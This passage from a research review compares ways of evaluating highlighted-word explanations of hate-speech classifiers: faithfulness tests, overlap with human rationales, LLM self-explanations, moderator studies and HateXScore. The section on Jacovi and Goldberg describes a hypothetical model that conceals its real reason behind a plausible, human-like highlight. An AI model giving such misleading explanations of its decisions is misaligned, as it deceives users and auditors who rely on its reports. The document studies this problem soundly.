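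The correlations between comprehensiveness and sufficiency were −0.52 and −0.74. Because lower sufficiency is better, set-ups that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. This is reassuring, since both are supposed to measure faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues instead call the relationship a trade-off.

### Human picks often fail the tests too

The words people marked overlap perfectly with themselves, so they would pass the removal tests if overlap with people guaranteed faithfulness. Carton and colleagues checked this on six datasets, including Wikipedia comments with personal attacks, film reviews and questions about short texts. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, then either removed the marked words or kept only those words.

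The words that people picked often scored poorly on faithfulness to the model. Their comprehensiveness was between about 0.3 and 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, and far lower for the two simplest models. But on five of the six datasets, the human picks were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simple models, so a better classifier didn't necessarily rely more on the words that people chose.

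A poor result can mean that people left out something useful. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. Either attack was enough to produce the verdict, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. A poor result can also mean that the model hasn't learned what people know. In another example, one sentence says that a man sits on a couch and a second says that he is "laying down". Annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which is all a person needs to spot the contradiction. With only those words, the model lost nearly all confidence in its verdict.

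Carton and colleagues removed a growing share of words from each human rationale and repeated the tests. For the personal attacks and the two sets of film reviews, the remaining words stayed sufficient even after many had been removed, while comprehensiveness fell quickly. This suggests that the rationales contain several words that can each support the verdict. A highlighter that picks different insults than the annotators did can therefore still be faithful to the model.

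RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the words people marked sometimes kept changing considerably. Two versions of a model can therefore be equally accurate but depend on those words to different degrees. A team that updates its classifier would have to repeat its faithfulness test even if the accuracy stays the same.

### Language models that explain themselves

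A large language model can classify a text and then list words as reasons for the classification. The list often sounds convincing because the model learned from text in which people give reasons, but it may reveal little about what produced the classification. The problem is greater when one model supplies reasons for another model's classification. Rehman and colleagues do this in their final explanations, which combine words listed by Llama 3.1 with words chosen using their classifier's scores.

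Self-explanations contain some information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on one-word explanations made their explanations faithful more often, even when they could use several words.

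*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) had four language models classify texts and then pick out the words that supported their answers, and compared these with the words people picked. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about climate change.

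They then masked words in the reviews and the forced-labour articles and measured how the model's preference for its original answer changed. Masking the words the model had picked weakened this preference at least as much as masking the words people had picked. On the forced-labour articles, a model could therefore pick words that affected its answer even when few of them matched the words people picked. But the test covered only correct answers, and explanations are often most needed when a model is wrong.

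Brandl and Eberle also tested two explanation methods that, like integrated gradients, use the model's internals. These often gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, and masking their top picks at first reduced the model's preference less than masking the self-picked words did. But the comparison favoured the self-explanations, because the researchers masked the self-picked and human-picked words in the order that reduced the preference fastest, while they masked the explanation methods' picks in the order those methods ranked them. When they masked the self-picked words in random order, the early drop was much smaller.

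In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) avoided broken sentences by having models edit the text. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families first classified a text, then edited it as little as possible to reverse their own classification, and finally classified the edited version. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the classification changed. They measured plausibility as the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence.

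Larger models did better on both faithfulness (a correlation of 0.87 with model size) and the share of edits on human-marked words (0.78). So the two can improve together as models become more capable. This may not continue indefinitely, since all ten models date from 2024 and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear link between size and faithfulness among companies' closed models.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tested instructions that told the models to list the words behind their verdict first and then edit only those words. These instructions produced the highest share of edits on human-marked words in 15 of 20 comparisons, but the researchers report that this approach "does not consistently improve faithfulness". The edits changed the verdict more often than those made under the basic instructions in 11 cases and less often in nine. For the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters,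 the share of edits to film reviews that fell on human-marked words rose from 0.425 to 0.602, while the share of edited reviews that reversed the verdict fell from 0.920 to 0.824.

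## When overlap with human picks is worth measuring

Overlap with human picks can't show why a classifier labeled a post as it did, but some uses of highlights don't require knowing why. A team may only want to know which words to replace, or to help a moderator read a post faster. The usefulness of the Jaccard index depends on the purpose, and each purpose has a more direct test.

### Choosing words to replace

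HCDIR uses its highlights to decide which words of a hateful comment to replace, so they should roughly match the words people find hateful, whatever the classifier relied on. If the classifier reacted to "Veltrans" but the highlighter picks "vermin", the rewriting step still gets a word worth replacing. Low overlap with human picks is therefore a useful warning, and it takes little effort to compute. Precision and recall are more informative than the Jaccard index for this purpose because they separate missed insults from needless replacements.

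Perfect overlap doesn't guarantee a good rewrite. If the annotator and the system both pick only "vermin" in the Veltrans sentence, the index is 1, but the result might be "Send the Veltrans back, they are guests", which is still a call to expel them. The replacement step can also fail. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore, the similarity measure they use to choose among candidate sentences, doesn't measure hatefulness. Choosing the candidate closest to a hateful original could favour a hateful replacement. In one failure they print, an insult at the start of a sentence about the city of Gorakhpur becomes a Hindi word for a tout or pimp. They report that the system often fails when an insult opens the sentence or several insults appear together.

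Rating the rewritten sentences tests HCDIR's usefulness directly, so the students' average ratings of 4.1, 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5 are better evidence of it than the Jaccard index of 0.5. But the students rated only how much of the hate had been removed, so a rewrite that turned the comment into nonsense could have received a 5. They also had no other system's rewrites for comparison.

A fuller test would check whether each rewrite keeps the writer's point and reads naturally. It would also include rewrites that start from the students' picks, from a word list and from random words. If the students' picks led to an average rating of 4.3 and the system's picks to 4.0, matching the students perfectly would raise the average by only 0.3. The rest of the shortfall would come from the replacement step.

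### Helping moderators decide

A moderator deciding whether a post breaks a rule needs to find the offending words, and can find them without knowing the classifier's reasons. Highlights that match people's picks should therefore help, and a team can test this by timing moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat.

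Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. One setting showed only the post. Another added a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke. The third highlighted parts of the post and tagged the role of each. In the Veltrans sentence, such tags would mark "Veltrans" as the target and "vermin" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the blocks of posts, so that no setting always had the easier ones.

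| | Rule description | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (p = 0.94) | −1.34 seconds (p < 0.001) |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post, so the tagged words saved 7.4% of their time, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and 84% preferred the tagged words. The three moderators who were slower with tags had all started with them, when they may still have been slow because the posts were unfamiliar.

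Calabrese and colleagues took these highlights from human annotations and added errors on purpose, because the best available model reached an F1 of only 53% at producing such explanations. One post in ten broke no rule, and another one in ten came with a wrong explanation. The experiment shows how useful mostly correct highlights are, which supports using overlap as a first screen for a moderation tool. But HCDIR offers only highlights, and no setting showed highlights without tags, so the tags may have produced much of the effect.

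A team would have to repeat the timing with its own model's highlights and check whether the wrong ones mislead anyone. The Snapchat moderators were no less accurate on posts with wrong explanations, but less experienced people may be easier to sway. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

### Finding a classifier that relies on group names

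Someone auditing a classifier needs to know the reasons for its decisions, so the individual mismatches matter more than the score. Suppose an annotator marks "Send", "back" and "vermin". One classifier's top words are "back", "vermin" and "they", and another's are "back", "vermin" and "Veltrans". Both lists score 0.5, but only the second suggests that the classifier treats the group's name as a sign of hate. A team should list the words that the model picked and the annotators didn't, with a count for each.

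The same fault can go unnoticed when the model's picks match the human ones, because HateXplain's annotators often marked group names. A classifier that flags every post containing a group name will therefore sometimes pick the same words they did. The list should include every group name the model picked, whether or not the annotators also marked it.

The direct test is to check how the classifier rates posts that name a group. Mathew and colleagues did this with three measures, each giving the probability that the classifier rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first measure, both posts name the group. In the second, only the normal post does, so the score falls when the classifier flags harmless mentions. In the third, only the toxic post does, so the score falls when the classifier misses abuse of the group. They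 combined the results for ten communities with an average that gives extra weight to the worst ones. Each community's score is still worth checking, because their best classifier had a combined score of about 0.8 on the first measure but only about 0.7 for posts that mention Asian people.

### Training a classifier on human rationales

Human picks can also be used to train a classifier. A classifier normally learns by reducing a penalty for wrong labels. Mathew and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows as the classifier's attention moves away from the words that annotators marked. The table compares classifiers with and without the second penalty. Higher is better in every column, and the IoU-F1 is calculated from the classifier's attention.

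| Classifier | Human rationales in training | Both posts name the group | Only the normal post does | Only the toxic post does | IoU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN with attention | No | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.167 |
| BiRNN-HateXplain | Yes | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.222 |
| BERT | No | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.130 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Yes | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.120 |

Rationales improved five of the six bias scores, although Mathew and colleagues write that bias fell on all the measures. On the sixth, the older network became more likely to confuse harmless mentions with abuse. Mathew and colleagues credit the improvement to the group names inside the rationales. BERT's bias fell while its overlap with human picks got slightly worse, so a team that used overlap as a guide to bias would have chosen the more biased version.

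SRA, short for Supervised Rational Attention, uses a similar second penalty, and *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* shows what happens as that penalty gets stronger:

total penalty = penalty for wrong labels + α × (distance between attention and human marks)

| α | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | F1 for the labels | Bias score, both posts name the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
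| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.716 |

IoU-F1 rose thirtyfold, but the bias score barely changed. On the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain, the same bias score fell from 0.920 at an α of 0.05 to 0.869 at an α of 20. Training on rationales therefore does not reliably produce the bias reduction that Mathew and colleagues found. The SRA paper reports a high score of 0.835 for recognising abuse of named groups and attributes this to the rationales, but its version without them scored 0.817.

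Overlap also loses most of its value as independent evidence once training rewards it. Suppose that without such training, 60% of classifiers that rely on the right words match people's picks closely, and 20% of those that rely on the wrong words do. A close match is then three times as common in the first group as in the second. If training for overlap raises these figures to 95% and 90%, a close match is almost no help in telling the two groups apart. It still shows that the model can predict people's marks on new posts, which is useful for choosing words to replace.

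SRA's highlights come from one of BERT's 144 attention heads, components that weight the tokens when the network combines them. The second penalty pushes that head towards the words people marked, but the other 143 can still carry information from other words. Training any of the twelve heads in the same layer gave a similar IoU-F1, between 0.528 and 0.551. Human-like attention in one head is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its verdict.

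Training also copies the annotators' doubtful choices. In one of the paper's examples, a writer tells someone to go back to where they came from, then denies hating all immigrants. BERT without rationale training paid most attention to "you", "go" and "back". SRA moved the attention to "hate" and "all", which the paper presents as an improvement because annotators had marked those words. But the demand to leave is arguably the hateful part, and the new highlights fall on the disclaimer.

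### What the training does to faithfulness

With an α of 10, removing the words SRA highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.417 on HateXplain, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT's attention. On the Portuguese comments, the drop was 0.454 for SRA, compared with 0.909 and 0.846 for two other explanation methods on the same type of model. SRA did worse than all three on this measure but better on sufficiency. Shorter highlights may explain part of the gap, since SRA found only 58% of the English words that people had marked, and removing fewer words usually lowers confidence less.

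The paper gives no comprehensiveness scores for other values of α, so we can't tell whether faithfulness fell as overlap rose. Mathew and colleagues did vary the strength of their penalty, and found that a stronger penalty improved plausibility and sufficiency but worsened comprehensiveness.

The results differ when researchers explain the trained classifier with a method that the training did not target. Rehman and colleagues trained two classifiers in each of three languages, with and without human rationales, and explained them with LIME. Adding the rationales improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all six comparisons. The table gives comprehensiveness for their Hindi classifiers and for BERT in HateXplain.

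| Classifier | Explanation method | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, Hindi | LIME | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| MuRIL, Hindi | LIME | 0.559 | 0.689 |
| BERT, HateXplain | LIME | 0.436 | 0.500 |
| BERT, HateXplain | Attention | 0.447 | 0.424 |

One reading is that training on rationales makes a classifier depend more on a few strong words, while making its attention a poorer guide to which words those are. But the differences for BERT are small, and a classifier can show a larger drop in confidence simply because it was more confident to begin with. Still, a team that trains on human rationales would be better off explaining the resulting classifier with a method other than attention.

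### Combining human rationales with a language model

X-MuTeST, the full system that Rehman and colleagues propose, uses human rationales only at the start. For three passes through the data, it trains the classifier's attention towards the human marks. It then replaces those marks with words that influence the classifier. It finds these words by comparing the classifier's output for the whole sentence with its output for single words, pairs and triples. (The printed formula gives a high score to a phrase whose output on its own differs from the full sentence's, which would rank "the" above "vermin", so the code probably works differently.) The final explanation also includes Llama 3.1's list of hateful words.

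In Hindi, this combination reached a token F1 of 0.434 against human marks, compared with 0.412 for the MuRIL version without Llama's words or the second training stage. Llama alone had a higher IoU-F1 than the full system, 0.306 against 0.267, but it classified only 52% of posts correctly. About two-thirds of the Hindi posts are not hateful, so labelling every post "not hateful" would have been more accurate. A model can therefore pick out hateful words about as well as a specialised system and still be nearly useless for deciding which posts are hateful.

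Adding Llama's words therefore makes sense if the aim is to show a moderator everything that might be offensive, but not if the highlights are supposed to explain the classifier.

### Whether an explanation should aim to convince

Some researchers object to plausibility as a goal, regardless of its effect on the scores. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical model whose first part selects words from a film review and whose second part labels the review using only those words. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first part predicts a negative label because it associates "Iran" with bad reviews. Since it was trained to select words as people do, it passes on "disappointed" instead, and the second part also labels the review negative. The highlight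 matches what a person would pick, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that persuasion serves the person giving an explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision and perhaps dispute it. If the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is "an ethical issue".

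Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) take a more favorable view in *Unifying VXAI*. They reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and drew up seven properties that an explanation should have. They include plausibility, or fit with human expectations, because people have to interpret an explanation before it can help them. But when in doubt, they call fidelity, their term for faithfulness, the most critical. They also share the concerns about Goodhart's law and low scores for truthful explanations of a flawed model.

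The two papers thus agree that faithfulness comes first, and they disagree about less than it seems. The ethical objection is convincing when training has pushed a system's highlights towards human picks and the system still presents them as the classifier's reasons. The objection is weak against the tags in the Snapchat experiment, which point a moderator to a possible breach of the rules and need not be presented as an account of the classifier. Choosing the clearest of several equally faithful explanations doesn't mislead users either. Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal allows that choice. The model first classifies the whole text, then selects words as evidence, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same verdict.

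### Scoring an explanation without human picks

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, replace overlap with four checks on a written explanation from a language model. The score is the average of the four:

- The explanation must state whether the text is hateful, which earns 1 or 0.
- It must quote part of the text. For a hateful verdict, this check earns the change in the model's probability when a program masks the quoted words.
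- It must name a protected group from a list that the user can adapt to a platform's policy, which earns 1 or 0.
- The parts must fit together. A hateful verdict earns 1 only if the explanation names a group and masking the quote changes the probability by at least 0.3.

Suppose an explanation labels the Veltrans sentence hateful, quotes "they are vermin" and names the Veltrans, who are on the list. If masking the quote lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.35, the score is (1 + 0.60 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.90. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the score is (1 + 0.10 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.53. An explanation can score above 0.5 even when the quote barely affected the verdict, so the four parts are more informative than their average.

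The quotation check can distinguish models with similar accuracy. On HateXplain posts, Mistral-7B gave the right label 67% of the time and LLaMA-8B 64%, but their average quotation scores were 0.195 and 0.640. Both are older, small models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

A flaw in the printed formulas prevents any explanation of a non-hateful verdict from scoring above 0.75. The explanation loses a point for consistency if it names a group and a point for identification if it doesn't. But GPT-4o averaged 0.942 on a Korean data set, which suggests the code treats such cases differently.

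Three experts assessed 600 explanations from GPT-4o. The automatic checks agreed with the experts on quotations and groups about as well as the experts agreed with one another. When the model's verdict contradicted the data set's label, the experts preferred the model's verdict in 74.8% of cases with a score above 0.5 and in 22.7% of the others. Hu and Lee suggest using high scores to find labels to recheck. But the experts read the explanations before they judged the posts, so a well-written explanation may have influenced their judgement. Having a second group judge the posts without the explanations would show how much of the 74.8% came from the posts themselves.
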